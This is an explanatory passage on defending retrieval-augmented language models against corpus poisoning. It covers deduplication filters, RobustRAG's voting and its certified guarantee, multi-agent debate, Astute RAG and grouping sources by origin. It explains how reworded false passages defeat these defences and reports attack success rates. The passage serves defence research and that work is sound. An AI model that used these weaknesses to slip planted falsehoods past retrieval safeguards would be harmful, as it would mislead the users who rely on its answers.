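The simplest defence deletes repeated documents before the model sees them. Zou and colleagues tested this by computing a fingerprint of each passage and removing any whose fingerprint had already occurred. The filter didn't change the false passages' success rate in any of their six tests, because a language model had written each false passage separately and no two were identical. On Natural Questions, the success rate was 97% with and without the filter.

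A filter of this kind catches exact copies, such as the repeated tables in the experiment by Schuster and colleagues, but not rewordings. A stricter filter could compare meanings instead of characters, but it would throw away real corroboration along with the copies, because two independent reports of the same fact also have nearly the same meaning. Training a model to disregard repeated text carries the same risk.

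### Answering from each document and then voting

Another defence prevents false passages from influencing how the model reads the genuine ones. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, which splits the retrieved passages into separate groups, has the model answer from each group alone, and combines the answers. One version collects the keywords from each answer, keeps those that appear in enough answers, and has the model write a final answer from them. It counts a keyword once per answer, so repeating a claim within a passage does not give it more weight.

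The researchers tested three models, mostly with one corrupted passage among ten. Attacks that had succeeded more than 90% of the time succeeded about 10% of the time against RobustRAG. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, RobustRAG answered 71% of questions correctly with no corrupted passages, compared with 69% for an ordinary system. For 38% of questions, the researchers could prove that no single corrupted passage, whatever it contained, would make the answer wrong.

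The proof is easiest to see with a plain vote on a multiple-choice question. Suppose a system retrieves k passages, of which k′ are false, and each passage casts one vote. The false passages can add at most k′ votes to a rival answer, so the right answer is safe if

votes for the right answer − votes for its nearest rival > k′,

counting only the votes of the k − k′ genuine passages.

If one of ten passages about the fastest land animal is false, nine genuine passages remain. Perhaps five of them support "cheetah", one mistakenly supports "leopard", and three don't answer the question. "Cheetah" then leads by 4 votes, which is more than the one false vote, so the answer is safe. If four of the ten are rewordings of one false passage, six genuine ones remain. Even if four of those support "cheetah" and none supports "leopard", the lead of 4 only equals the number of false votes, so the guarantee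 fails. With five false passages, the guarantee always fails because the lead among the other five can't exceed 5.

Voting therefore builds in the counting error, since four rewordings of one text receive four votes. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that the problem makes sense only when useful genuine passages outnumber malicious ones. They assume that the model has no reliable prior knowledge to decide between them.

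Voting should work much better against a passage that claims broad agreement. The ToxicRAG passage would get one vote no matter how many authorities it named, though Lu and colleagues tested no defences. The vote would still need more than one genuine passage on the other side, which their Natural Questions collection could rarely supply.

Wang and colleagues tried a debate instead of a vote. Each document goes to a separate copy of the model, the copies answer and revise their answers over up to three rounds, and another copy writes the final response. On RAMDocs, the debate scored 34.4% with Llama-3.3-70B, compared with 32.6% for placing all the documents in one prompt. The gains were larger for Qwen2.5-72B (26.4% against 20.6%) and GPT-4o-mini (28.0% against 25.0%). The debate also lost accuracy as the number of false documents grew, though it remained more accurate than the other systems.

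### Grouping documents by origin

Astute RAG groups documents by what they claim. In *One Shot Dominance*, this reduced AuthChain's average success to between 29% and 41%, less than half its usual rate on each of the three question sets. But Astute RAG's large drop in performance on RAMDocs suggests that it works much less well when several documents back the same falsehood. Grouping by agreement is naturally prone to this, because rewordings of one text agree with one another.

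Grouping passages by origin would address the counting error. If all passages from one origin counted as one vote, the four rewordings about the leopard would give it one vote against four for the cheetah. RobustRAG could do this with little change, since it already answers from groups of passages, but it groups passages that are next to each other in the search ranking. None of these studies tested grouping by origin. It would not help where genuine sources are missing, and neither would Naphade's advice to retrieve dissenting documents.

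It is hard to know where a passage came from. Xiang and colleagues do not rely on search rank or dates because an attacker can manipulate both. Web addresses are also unreliable when one publisher runs many sites. The Pravda network publishes through about 150 sites, so a system that treated each site as a separate source would count one publisher about 150 times. Grouping the sites correctly requires evidence of common ownership or copying, which the text of a single article seldom contains.
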